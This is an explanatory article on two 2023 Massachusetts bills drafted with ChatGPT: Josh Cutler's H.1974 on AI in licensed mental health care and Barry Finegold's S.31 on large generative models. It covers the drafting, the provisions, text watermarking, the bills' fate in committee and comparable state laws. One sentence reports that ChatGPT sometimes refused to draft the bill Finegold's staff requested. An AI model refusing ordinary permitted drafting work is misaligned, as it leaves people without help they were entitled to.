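# Josh Cutler and the Massachusetts AI bills drafted with ChatGPT

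## Josh Cutler and how two bills came to be written with ChatGPT

In January 2023, two Democrats in the Massachusetts legislature each filed a bill on artificial intelligence (AI) written with help from the chatbot ChatGPT. Representative Josh Cutler's bill, H.1974, would have regulated the use of AI in mental health care. Senator Barry Finegold's bill, S.31, would have regulated companies that operate large generative models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The bills had different texts, but they are easy to confuse because they were filed four days apart and reporters often covered them together.

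### Cutler's career

Cutler was a newspaper editor before he entered politics. He grew up in Duxbury, a coastal town south of Boston, and earned his law degree at Suffolk University while he was editor in chief of the local paper, the Duxbury Clipper. He later became its publisher. He described journalism, law and public policy as "three legs of a stool" in a profile by his alma mater, Skidmore College, *Josh Cutler ’94 named Mass. Undersecretary of Apprenticeship* (2024).

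Cutler won the House seat for the 6th Plymouth district in November 2012 and held it from January 2013 to February 2024. He worked mainly on labor issues, such as wage transparency, apprenticeships and the hiring of disabled people. For his last two terms he was House chair of the Joint Committee on Labor and Workforce Development. Joint committees have members from both the House and the Senate and do most of the early work on Massachusetts bills. He also co-chaired the state's Future of Work Commission and a subcommittee on disability employment, according to the Whitman-Hanson Express, a local newspaper.

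Two of his lesser interests, new technology and mental health, relate more directly to the AI bill. By June 2022 he was co-chair of a House caucus on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. That month his office announced a bill to train workers for the blockchain industry (*New bill promotes emerging blockchain technology industry workforce*, 2022). The state's association of mental health counselors had once named him legislator of the year, and in the 2023–2024 session he filed three other bills that went to the same mental health committee as H.1974.

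In early January 2024, Governor Maura Healey's administration announced that Cutler would join the state's labor department to lead the division that oversees apprenticeships, along with economic research and policy on the "future of work". iBerkshires printed the announcement as *Governor Names Undersecretary of Apprenticeship Work Based Learning and Policy*. By May 2026 his title had become Undersecretary of Labor, according to the department's press release *Massachusetts Selected for National Apprenticeship Initiative*.

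### The chatbot and the legislature

ChatGPT was about two months old when Cutler and Finegold filed their bills. OpenAI, a California company, had released it in November 2022. Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023) explained to readers that it was a website, free for the time being, where people typed in questions or directions and got back conversation, term papers, sonnets or recipes. ChatGPT had passed 30 million users in those two months, according to New York Times figures in LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention to AI* (2023). School districts were banning it because they feared students would use it to write their homework.

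ChatGPT can imitate a bill fairly easily because it composes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and bills have a stock structure: a statement of purpose, some definitions, a list of duties, and a clause on enforcement. Both Massachusetts bills follow this structure, and both open with a sentence of the form "The purpose of this ... is to regulate". These similarities are weak evidence of a common drafter, since plenty of human drafters write the same way.

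Filing a bill is also easy. In the General Court, the Massachusetts legislature, a bill comes attached to a petition from legislators or ordinary citizens. It first gets a docket number (House Docket 676 for Cutler's, Senate Docket 1827 for Finegold's) and later the bill number people usually know it by. One chamber refers the bill to a joint committee and the other concurs. For H.1974, both happened on 16 February 2023, according to the bill history on the legislature's page for *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2023).

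The joint committee then schedules a hearing and decides what to recommend. It can send a bill onward, often to the Ways and Means committee of one chamber, which is how far Cutler's bill on apprenticeship standards got in the same session. It can write a new draft to replace one or more bills. Or it can put a bill into a study order, which sends a group of bills for further study and usually ends their progress until the next session. Thousands of bills enter this process and few become law, so a legislator's decision to file a ChatGPT draft is very little evidence of whether colleagues thought it was good.

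The public record clearly shows two separate bills. The Massachusetts Legislature's list of Cutler's bills for 2023–2024 has more than 70 entries, and H.1974 is the one on AI. Its only petitioners were Cutler and Representative Vanna Howard. S.31, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT*, had two petitioners, Finegold and Senator Adam Gomez, and Cutler does not appear on the legislature's page for it. The two were not companion bills, which have the same or nearly the same text in each chamber. H.1974 went to the committee on mental health, and S.31 went to the committee on information technology and cybersecurity.

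Some early coverage blurred the difference between the two bills. WBZ NewsRadio, a Boston station, introduced them as two proposals to regulate the use of ChatGPT. That fairly describes Finegold's bill, but Cutler's was about therapists and other licensed professionals who use any company's AI to help treat patients.

### Two accounts of the drafting

"I entered a very brief query and it generated this legislation," Cutler wrote on LinkedIn, in a statement that WBZ NewsRadio quoted. He found the software "rather amazing, and somewhat terrifying at the same time". In the quoted passage, he doesn't give the query or say whether he or anyone else edited the result.

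The bill does look hastily written. Its first line, in the legislature's published text of *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), would insert one new section into chapter 123 of the state's General Laws, after section 36C. But the line is followed by four sections, numbered 1 to 4, rather than a single section 36D. They read like a free-standing law and refer to themselves as "this act". Perhaps someone put the customary amending sentence above ChatGPT's output and left the output mostly unchanged. That would fit what Cutler wrote, though the text alone can't confirm it.

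Finegold's office had a harder time. He and his staff had to "nudge" the program with repeated prompts to get a workable draft, he told MassLive in an interview that Governing reprinted as *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*. Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to draft the bill, stopped halfway through an answer, or returned the staff's own input in an unusable form. It also could not fully format a bill in the style of the General Laws.

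Part of the difference probably comes from what each man asked for. Finegold wanted his bill to include a role for the attorney general, risk assessments and something about plagiarism, and he told WBZ NewsRadio that his office had to raise these with the program. His bill is also longer, which gave the program more chances to stop partway through. Cutler picked the subject ("I chose behavioral health," he said later) but seems to have accepted what the program wrote about it.

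Finegold said that ChatGPT "got us 70 percent of what we needed" for S.31, and several accounts of the bill repeat the number. He was estimating how close the draft came to being usable, not the share of the words that ChatGPT wrote. He compared the program to a self-driving car, which does well on dry streets and badly in snow. His spokesperson gave the same figure to Li, in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, and said that it had taken "some poking and prodding" to get even that far.

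According to the office, ChatGPT defined a key term, expanded the list of operating standards that companies would have to meet, and clarified how a company would register with the attorney general. The office did not identify the term, but it must be one of the two the bill defines, "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" or "parameter". All three contributions elaborated on existing ideas. People set the bill's aims, formatted it, and did whatever was needed to complete the remaining 30 percent.

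S.31 ends with a disclaimer that any mistakes in the bill are the fault of its human authors and not of the language model. Of the contributions credited to ChatGPT, reporters liked this one best. Finegold's office told Axios that ChatGPT had added the disclaimer without being prompted, while MassLive presented it as something that Finegold and his staff wanted to make clear. Both can be true, since the staff chose to leave it in. But the office is the only source for the claim that the disclaimer was unprompted, and it had a reason to make that claim because it was using the bill to show what the program could do.

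Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, told Li that text from ChatGPT is often "a bit vapid and a bit empty" and that he saw the same fault in S.31. He thought the exercise was fun and provocative, but that the provisions on discrimination and plagiarism were too loosely defined. He also thought that people who edit an AI draft, as Finegold's staff did, have a solid claim to authorship. By that reasoning, Cutler's claim to H.1974 would be weaker if he really did file what the program gave him.

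### The drafting as a message

Finegold made his use of ChatGPT part of his argument for the bill, S.31. His spokesperson told Li that the office had used the program to "illustrate its power", and Finegold told MassLive that he wanted to show both what the technology could do and why it needed rules. He therefore advertised its use in the bill itself. The title starts with "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT", and the closing disclaimer in the text that the legislature published as *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) repeats the phrase.

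Cutler's bill, H.1974, never mentions ChatGPT, and its title is "An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in providing mental health services". People knew the chatbot had helped draft it because Cutler told them on LinkedIn. By July 2023 he was playing down its role. In an interview for CommonWealth Beacon's *Does artificial intelligence belong in therapy*, he called it "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing" and said the substance of the bill mattered more. He said this half a year after the headlines, but it is consistent with the plain title he had filed in January.

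### Who was first

Several people have been credited with the first legislation written by AI. WBZ NewsRadio reported in its story on Cutler and Finegold that nobody had used ChatGPT to help write legislation before. MassLive said only that Finegold's bill appeared to be "one of the first" in Massachusetts. Later accounts tend to leave out Cutler. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) mentions only one Massachusetts legislator as a precedent, and the quotation about 70 percent shows that this was Finegold.

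Cutler filed first, on 16 January 2023, and Finegold filed on 20 January. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, followed on 26 January with a resolution in the US House of Representatives. Lieu had asked ChatGPT to write a resolution in his name supporting Congress focusing on AI, and he published both the prompt and the result. The result was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). That same week, Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read a one-minute speech written by ChatGPT on the House floor.

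In *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release, Lieu claimed only a federal first, which the Massachusetts bills do not contradict. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu later called the resolution the first bill ever written by AI in a fact sheet. That is wrong because both Massachusetts bills were filed earlier and the resolution was not a bill. It would have expressed the House's support for an idea without changing any law.

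In May 2023, New York Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduced a bill that would entitle renters to a copy of their lease. He had asked Auto-GPT, a program built on the same technology as ChatGPT, to find a gap in state law and fill it. City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill* (2023) described the bill's note crediting the AI as probably the first of its kind, but S.31 in Massachusetts had carried such a note since January. Vanel has a better claim to having introduced the first bill whose idea came from an AI, since Cutler and Finegold had each brought their own ideas.

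Cutler's is the earliest known filing of a bill written with ChatGPT, but there may have been earlier ones. ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022, and a legislator could have used it without saying so, leaving no more trace in the text than Cutler did. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) identifies an ordinance that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed in 2023 as the first such text to become law.

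Since then the practice has become common. *A State of the Art Welcome* (McNally) reports a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which the share of legislative staff who use AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. By August 2026, lawyers for the US Congress were complaining that AI-drafted bills took longer to fix than to draft (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). South Dakota Representative Scott Odenbach told Hult that he had asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills but could not recall which ones (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*).

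## What the two bills would have required

### Who and what Cutler's bill covered

The Massachusetts Legislature's text of H.1974 is very short, with three definitions, four clauses of duties and one penalty. The definitions determine most of what the bill would have done and would have failed to do.

The mental health bill defines AI as "any technology that can simulate human intelligence" and gives four examples. Two are broad fields, natural language processing and machine learning. The other two are steps in building a chatbot: training a language model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. A therapist who uses a finished chatbot does neither, but this probably wouldn't have mattered in practice, because the examples only illustrate the general definition. That definition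 is so broad that it could cover a simple program that scores a depression questionnaire, if scoring one counts as simulating intelligence.

"Mental health services" are services that a licensed mental health professional provides to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders. A "licensed mental health professional" is anyone with a Massachusetts license to provide mental health services. These definitions are circular if read strictly, since each relies on the other, but a list of professions makes clear that psychiatrists, psychologists, licensed counselors and clinical social workers count. A service therefore falls under the bill only if a licensed person provides it.

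### What a therapist would have had to do

A professional who wanted to provide services through AI would have had to "first seek approval" from their profession's licensing board. Read literally, this would have allowed a psychologist to start after applying, while still waiting for an answer. A court would probably have read "seek" as "obtain", because the clause would otherwise have had little effect.

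H.1974 sets no standard for approval and no deadline for the boards to decide. It also doesn't specify whether they would be approving the professional, the software or a particular use of it. Nor does it specify whether a psychologist would have to apply again if a company replaced the model underlying an approved chatbot, or whether the social workers' board would have to accept what the psychologists' board had approved. A legislature can leave such details to regulations, but the bill doesn't require the boards to write any.

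Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health*, reviewed bills from all 50 states and cited H.1974 as one that would have licensing boards explicitly approve clinical uses of AI. They saw advantages in using boards, which know clinical practice and already enforce ethical rules. They also warned that licensed clinicians may lack the expertise to check whether an algorithm is reliable or biased.

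The mental health bill would also have required any AI system used in care to be designed to put patients' safety and well-being first. Developers design the software, but the bill could have punished only licensed professionals, so a psychologist could have faced discipline for a design decision made at a company they had never dealt with. The same clause would have required a licensed professional to monitor the system "continuously". That word is too strong for a weekly look at the transcripts, but if it meant reading every exchange as it happened, a chatbot would have saved therapists little time and couldn't have run overnight without staff.

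The last two duties overlap. One clause requires professionals to inform patients that AI is part of their treatment and to offer them treatment from a licensed professional. The next requires them to disclose the use of AI in advance and obtain informed consent, which already covers the notice in the first clause. The offer of a licensed professional is also oddly worded, because everyone the bill protects is by definition already a licensed professional's patient. The clause presumably means treatment by a human instead of the software.

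Informed consent is one of H.1974's more distinctive features. Shumate and colleagues found an explicit informed consent requirement in only 4 of the 143 relevant bills they analyzed, and a right to choose a human service over AI in 9. No clause in H.1974 deals with patients' records or with what a software company may do with them, although CommonWealth Beacon described the bill's rules as protecting "patient privacy and choice".

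The only penalty is discipline by the licensing board. There are no fines, patients get no new right to sue, and the attorney general has no role.

Nobody can tell from the text which of these faults came from ChatGPT.

### Three cases

H.1974 clearly covers a psychologist who offers patients chatbot sessions between appointments, because the psychologist is licensed and the AI is delivering treatment. The psychologist would have to seek the licensing board's approval, arrange for the chatbot to be monitored, explain it to each patient beforehand, get their consent, and see anyone who would rather talk to a person.

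It is less clear whether the duties would cover a counselor who sees patients in person and uses AI only to write up notes. They apply to professionals who provide services "through the use of AI". Read narrowly, the service is only the conversation, but a wider reading would include the notes as part of treatment, because later sessions and diagnoses rely on them. An invented symptom in the notes could harm a patient. CommonWealth Beacon described tests of GPT-4 that included medical note-taking, and the researchers who ran them warned that the model's errors can be subtle and convincing.

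On the wide reading, every Massachusetts psychiatrist who used ChatGPT to help with clinical care might have needed board approval, consent from each patient and continuous monitoring, even if they used it only to tidy up their writing. In one survey cited by Shumate and colleagues, 45 of 138 psychiatrists had used ChatGPT to help with clinical care.

The third case is a chatbot that a company offers directly to the public. H.1974 doesn't cover it, even if the conversation resembles therapy, because no licensed professional provides the service. Most of the activity is now in this category. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports that OpenAI engineers told Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, that 5 to 10 percent of the company's roughly 800 million users relied on ChatGPT for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people. KFF Health News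 also found about 45 "AI therapy" apps in Apple's App Store, and reported a poll in which nearly 60 percent of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a human professional.

### Koko

The same gap appears in the best-known controversy from the weeks when Cutler filed his bill, which involved Koko, an online service where people who are struggling get supportive messages from other users. In October 2022, Koko let those users draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and then edit, send or reject them. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test lasted a few days and produced about 30,000 messages. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that the company had supported about 4,000 people this way.

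Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people, largely because Morris had written that the messages stopped working "once people learned" a machine had helped write them. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, and that users had known all along. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) also says that recipients could always see when "Koko Bot" had helped. If that is right, the complaint about secrecy was mistaken, but users still may not have understood what they were agreeing to, and no ethics board had reviewed the test.

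Cutler's disclosure rule wouldn't have applied to Koko, which CommonWealth Beacon cited to explain why the rule was timely. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes Koko's helpers as people "without specialized training", so their messages are not "mental health services" under H.1974. Koko could have run the same test under the bill without the disclosure. The rule might have applied to a licensed counselor volunteering there, which would be strange, since that counselor is the helper best able to spot a bad draft.

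Shumate and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that rules that apply only to licensed clinicians miss life coaches, peer support groups and self-help platforms, and burden the people most likely to use AI responsibly. In Cutler's defense, licensing boards have little power over anyone but license holders, so a bill that works through them can hardly reach a software company. CommonWealth Beacon also presented the bill as a precaution in case chatbots moved into licensed care. H.1974 is a reasonable first attempt at that problem, which is much smaller than the problem of AI in mental health as a whole.

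### Finegold's bill and the billion-parameter line

Finegold's S.31 would instead have regulated companies, by adding a chapter 93A½ to the General Laws directly after chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law. According to the text from the Massachusetts Legislature, the new chapter would have applied to any company "operating" a large-scale generative AI model, meaning a machine learning model with at least one billion parameters that generates text or other output.

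In machine learning, parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. S.31 defines a parameter more loosely, as any variable or value that controls how a model operates or what it produces. That includes settings such as "temperature", which controls how random a chatbot's choice of words is and which a user can change without altering the model. Counting these settings would hardly change the total, because a model has a handful of them and billions of trained numbers. But the definition suggests that nobody with technical training checked it closely.

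The threshold of one billion parameters is a bigger problem, because it was low in 2023 and is very low now. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters, eight times the threshold. It is a small model from Meta that anyone can download and that university researchers use for experiments.

S.31 has no minimum number of users or revenue, so a ten-person firm that ran Llama-3.1-8B on its own computer to summarize invoices would apparently have had the same duties as OpenAI. The bill also doesn't define "operating", so it is unclear whether a firm that only paid for access to OpenAI's model would be "operating" it.

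### Six operating standards

Three of the six standards concern personal data. The company would have to take reasonable steps to secure the data of people whose information it used in training. It would also need informed consent before collecting, using or disclosing an individual's data, and would have to delete or de-identify data it no longer needed for the model's intended purpose.

The consent requirement is by far the most demanding of these. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, much of it about identifiable people who have never heard of the developer. S.31 makes no exception for public information, so a strict reading would require consent from everyone whose personal data appears in the training text. No company could get that consent for a model like ChatGPT. The attorney general might have written regulations that interpreted the requirement more narrowly,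 but the bill contains no guidance on how to do so.

Another standard forbids using the model to discriminate against people based on legally protected characteristics. This seems to make the company responsible for what its customers do, such as when a landlord asks a chatbot to help screen out certain tenants. The company would also have to carry out "regular" risk assessments of the design, development and use of its products. The bill doesn't specify how often, and the company wouldn't have to show the results to anyone.

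The remaining standard deals with plagiarism. The company would have to program the model to put a distinctive watermark in all the text it generates, or offer an authentication process that lets users check whether the model produced a given text. This process could be a searchable record of everything the model had written. Such a record would be hard to reconcile with the duty to delete personal data, since people reveal a lot about themselves in conversations with chatbots.

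### Can text be watermarked?

A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would fit. Normally the choice between them is random. With a watermark, it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. Someone who has the key can later check whether a passage's words match it more often than chance would explain.

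When Finegold filed S.31, watermarking was mostly theoretical. Dang, Lai and colleagues judged in *SoK* (2025) that watermarks were still not ready for real-world use, mainly because they made the models' output worse. They noted that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT and decided against using it.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, and Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide. The loss of quality looks smaller than Dang and colleagues feared. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of Google's method on Llama-3.1-8B and a similar model in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The watermark changed the quality of ordinary prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random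 seed did. On programming problems, it lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

A company could comply with a watermarking rule today, although not fully with the one in S.31, which covers "all text". A watermark is a pattern hidden in the choice of words, so text can't carry one where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =".

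Catching plagiarists is much harder. Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked passages. It then caught 39 percent of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56 to 59 percent of passages twice as long. On computer code, it did barely better than chance. They tested two small models with a simple detector, so the companies' own systems may well do better, but outsiders can't currently check. A student can also evade detection by having a second program paraphrase the text or by using a model without a watermark.

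False accusations are a further risk when watermarked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one million documents, 1,000 of them watermarked. A detector that catches 90 percent of the watermarked documents finds 900. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000, that adds 999 false alarms, and more than half of all the flags are wrong. The ratio would be much better at a college where many students use chatbots, but might not be at a publisher screening mostly human work.

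*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) concludes that watermarks are better suited to estimating how much AI text is in circulation than to judging individual documents, which was their purpose in S.31. The bill also doesn't specify who must be able to read the watermark. Only the authentication option mentions users, so a company could apparently have complied with a watermark that nobody outside the company could detect. For comparison, Anthropic's detector is open to approved groups such as regulators, researchers and educational organizations, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

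### Registration and enforcement

Companies would also have had to register with the attorney general and describe the model's size, training data, intended use and design, along with their practices for collecting, storing and securing data. The attorney general would have kept a public registry of the companies. It isn't clear whether the public would have seen the descriptions or only the names, and the bill has no protection for trade secrets.

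The new chapter would have taken effect on the 90th day after passage, and companies would have had another 90 days to register. If the bill had passed on 1 July 2023, the operating standards would have applied from 29 September, and companies would have had to register by 28 December. Companies would therefore have had three months to build a watermark or an authentication process, but six months for the easier task of registering. The bill sets no registration date for companies that launched their first model after the deadline.

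S.31 would have let the attorney general enforce its rules using a power from the state's consumer protection law. Under *Section 4* of that law (Massachusetts General Court), the attorney general can ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice and order repayment to people who lost money. A business that knew or should have known it was breaking the law can be liable for up to $5,000 per violation, plus the state's legal costs. Breaching an injunction can cost up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general must usually give the business five days' notice and a chance to talk first.

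S.31 doesn't say what counts as one violation. A single $5,000 penalty for failing to register would be trivial for OpenAI, but $5,000 for every answer without a watermark would be ruinous. The bill also gives individuals no right to sue. It cites only section 4 of the Massachusetts General Court's *Chapter 93A*, which provides for private lawsuits under sections 9 and 11.

### The professional or the company

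Bills in other states have also used both kinds of enforcement. Of the 143 bills that Shumate and colleagues analyzed, 39 tied violations to consumer protection law and 12 to professional discipline.

A licensing board knows what good therapy looks like and can take action against a psychologist who leaves patients to an unsafe chatbot, but it can't make the developer fix the chatbot. The attorney general can take action against the developer, but under S.31 would have been enforcing rules on watermarks and data practices, none specific to care. The two bills could have applied together, with H.1974 governing a psychologist who used a chatbot built on an OpenAI model and S.31 governing OpenAI.

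Together, the two bills would have done little for someone who confides in a public chatbot. S.31 would have required the chatbot's company to assess foreseeable risks, which ought to include bad advice to a suicidal user. But neither bill would have required the company to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, or barred it from calling its product a therapist, as some later state laws do.

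## Cutler's case for early rules and what became of the bills

### Cutler's argument

Between January and July 2023, Cutler argued for H.1974 on LinkedIn and in an interview with CommonWealth Beacon. In the post where he called ChatGPT "rather amazing, and somewhat terrifying", he wrote that many uses of AI "could be beneficial to society" but brought a need for "protections and guardrails", as quoted by WBZ NewsRadio. He was firmer about mental health, writing in a statement LexisNexis quoted in March that AI-driven care was "no longer just a futuristic concept" and that any use of AI in the field "must be carefully scrutinized".

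Cutler gave his fullest argument to CommonWealth Beacon in July. AI had not yet spread through licensed care, and he thought this was "all the more reason to do it now". He said legislators had not always been "ahead of the curve" on the internet, and he wanted them to be ahead on AI. He hoped the bill would get them to look at AI "in all facets of policy", so mental health was meant as a first case. He also pointed out that H.1974 did not ban the use of AI.

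Cutler didn't explain why acting early is better or say which mistakes about the internet he meant. The usual reason is that rules are more expensive to follow and meet more resistance once clinics and companies have built their work around a product.

In these statements Cutler talks about patients, disclosure and guardrails. He doesn't discuss catastrophic risk or AI systems escaping human control, so the word "terrifying" is weak evidence that he was worried about either.

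### The case for waiting

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a degree in computer science, argued the opposite in early 2023. "Before regulation, there needs to be agreement on what the dangers are," he said in remarks LexisNexis took from the New York Times. He was talking about Congress, where he thought most members did not know what AI was, but the point also applies to H.1974. A legislator who writes rules before therapists have settled on ways of using AI must guess which uses are dangerous. A wrong guess may block a useful tool, and nobody will notice the patients it would have helped.

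Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, later made this complaint about an Illinois law that bans AI therapy. He called it a "near lockout" that prevents "incremental, responsible deployments that could build public trust", according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (2025). Some evidence supports him. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to produce clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Pluribus News describes the results, from 106 patients who used the app, as promising. One trial of that size can't show that such chatbots are safe for everyone, but it suggests that a ban could keep helpful treatment from some patients.

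Cutler answered that his bill set conditions on AI and did not forbid it. This is a good answer for disclosure and consent. Telling patients that software is involved in their treatment makes sense however well the software works, so a legislator needs little foresight to require it. The answer is weaker for board approval, because without a standard or a deadline, a cautious board could have turned the rule into a ban by never approving anything.

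### H.1974 in committee

The legislature never debated that question at length in public. The House referred H.1974 to the Joint Committee on Mental Health, Substance Use and Recovery on 16 February 2023, and the committee scheduled a hearing for 10 July. It canceled the hearing a day after announcing it, then rescheduled it on the same day for the same time and room, according to the bill history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

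The hearing covered ten bills in two hours and twenty minutes, or about 14 minutes per bill. Several of the others, including one of Cutler's, H.1973, dealt with training and paying mental health workers. The Massachusetts Legislature's hearing page (2023) has a webcast but no transcript or written testimony.

The bill's history then has no entries for almost eleven months. Cutler left the House in February 2024 for his job in the labor department. On 6 June 2024 the committee put H.1974 and 29 other bills into a study order, H.4712, which is the last entry in H.1974's history. The order would let the committee study the bills during a recess and report back by 31 December 2024 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2024). It gives no reason for including any particular bill. One member, Representative Xiarhos, dissented.

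The loss of its sponsor probably wasn't what stopped the bill, though it can't have helped. The committee set aside 30 bills in the order, and only three were Cutler's. The others covered subjects such as opioid labels, sober homes and post-traumatic stress disorder. One of them, H.1986, would have created a commission on safe social media use and children's mental health. Cutler had complained about this kind of delay, and when the committee put off his AI bill in 2024, it was still putting off a study of social media.

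### From S.31 to a cybersecurity bill

Finegold's bill, S.31, got further but changed a great deal. The Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity heard it on 13 July 2023, according to the law firm Akin's *Massachusetts Senate Bill 31* (2023).

That month the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to S.31's rule on informed consent because it would have covered data unrelated to an AI model. CCIA (2023) wanted to limit the rule to data "actually used" for the model. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the change would not have solved the harder problem of getting consent from everyone who appears in the training text.

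In December the committee replaced S.31 and 12 other bills, two of them also Finegold's, with a new draft, S.2539. The 45-page draft was mostly about cybersecurity. Among other things, it would have required security training for all public employees, set up a board to write a state cybersecurity code, and banned armed robots. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee* (2023). Finegold said he was "proud to support" it and that it would create "guardrails for AI".

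The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (S.2539, 2023) repeats three of S.31's six operating standards almost word for word: securing the personal data used in training, getting informed consent, and deleting or de-identifying data that is no longer needed. S.31 would have placed these duties directly on companies with large models, while S.2539 would have had a new Automated Decision Making Control Board write regulations on them. The board could also have defined "informed consent", which might have made the consent rule workable.

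The board would have dealt with "automated decision systems", meaning programs that aim to aid or replace human decision-making. That would have included a bank's use of a chatbot to help decide on loans, but probably not a student's use of one to write a term paper, although plagiarism was something Finegold had set out to prevent. The board would have studied bias and set standards on it, whereas S.31 would have banned discriminatory uses outright.

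S.2539 dropped the watermark rule, the registry of AI companies, the regular risk assessments, the one-billion-parameter threshold and the disclaimer about human authors. Apart from the list of source bills at the front, it never mentions ChatGPT or generative AI.

Moore's announcement described a board that would study automated decisions and recommend rules to the legislature, but under the bill the board would have issued binding regulations itself. Each violation could have cost up to $1,000 per day, and the attorney general could also have enforced the rules through section 4 of chapter 93A, as in S.31.

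S.2539's emergency preamble declares it "necessary for the immediate preservation of the public safety". The bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means and stayed there until the legislature closed its record on 31 December 2024 with the entry "No further action taken". Moore filed a similar bill, S.49, two weeks later. On 12 November 2026, S.49 was in the same committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*.

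### Finegold's second attempt

Finegold returned to AI in 2025 with S.37, whose title refers to "economic development" as well as safety and does not mention ChatGPT. The bill focused on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and would have set up a trust fund to support the state's AI Hub. The technology committee replaced it with another new draft, S.2630, on 16 October 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025).

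The main aim was now to create a permanent board called MassCompute, which would promote AI development and write regulations with the attorney general, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). S.2630 also went to Senate Ways and Means. The committee had twice turned a Finegold bill on AI companies into one in which a new board would write many of the rules.

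### What other states were doing

H.1974 had few counterparts in 2023, although Texas legislators were considering a bill on AI in mental health care that spring. The best count of what followed comes from Shumate and colleagues, who searched the legislation database LegiScan on 19 May 2025. They looked for state bills from January 2022 onward that contained both a term for AI and one for mental health or health care. They found 793 and excluded 523 as irrelevant, 124 as companion bills or outdated versions, and three more on a closer look, which left 143.

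Only 28 of the 143 bills mentioned mental health explicitly. Another 79 would foreseeably have affected it, and 36 might have affected it incidentally. States had enacted 20 of the bills by then, including only three of the 28, in Utah and New York.

These numbers measure how often a subject came up, not how good or strict the bills were. The search would also miss general AI bills without any health terms, and S.31 appears to be one.

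One bill in the review, Rhode Island's HB 6285, closely resembles Cutler's H.1974. It had licensing boards approve clinical uses of AI, and it also covered monitoring by professionals, informed consent and professional discipline. Its drafters may have borrowed from H.1974, but the shared provisions don't prove it.

Most states that passed laws soon afterward chose stricter rules. Illinois and Nevada banned therapy chatbots in 2025, while Utah allowed them under conditions, such as telling users they are not talking to a human. The table compares H.1974 with the Illinois law as Pluribus News describes it.

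| Use of AI | H.1974 (Massachusetts, 2023) | Illinois law (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist has a chatbot treat patients | Allowed with board approval, continuous monitoring and consent | Banned |
| A company offers a therapy chatbot to the public | Not covered | Banned, along with advertising it |
| A therapist uses AI for appointments and billing | Probably not covered | Allowed |
| A therapist uses AI to take notes | Unclear | Allowed with the patient's consent |

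The Illinois law is stricter than H.1974 on treatment and clearer on paperwork. The biggest difference, shown in the second row, is that Illinois can act against a company that has no license to revoke. Cutler's bill, however, offered psychologists a legal way to try a well-tested chatbot with patients, which Illinois does not allow. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told a congressional panel in September 2025 that AI should "augment, not replace" clinical judgment. H.1974 could have accommodated that view fairly well if the boards had approved some uses of AI.

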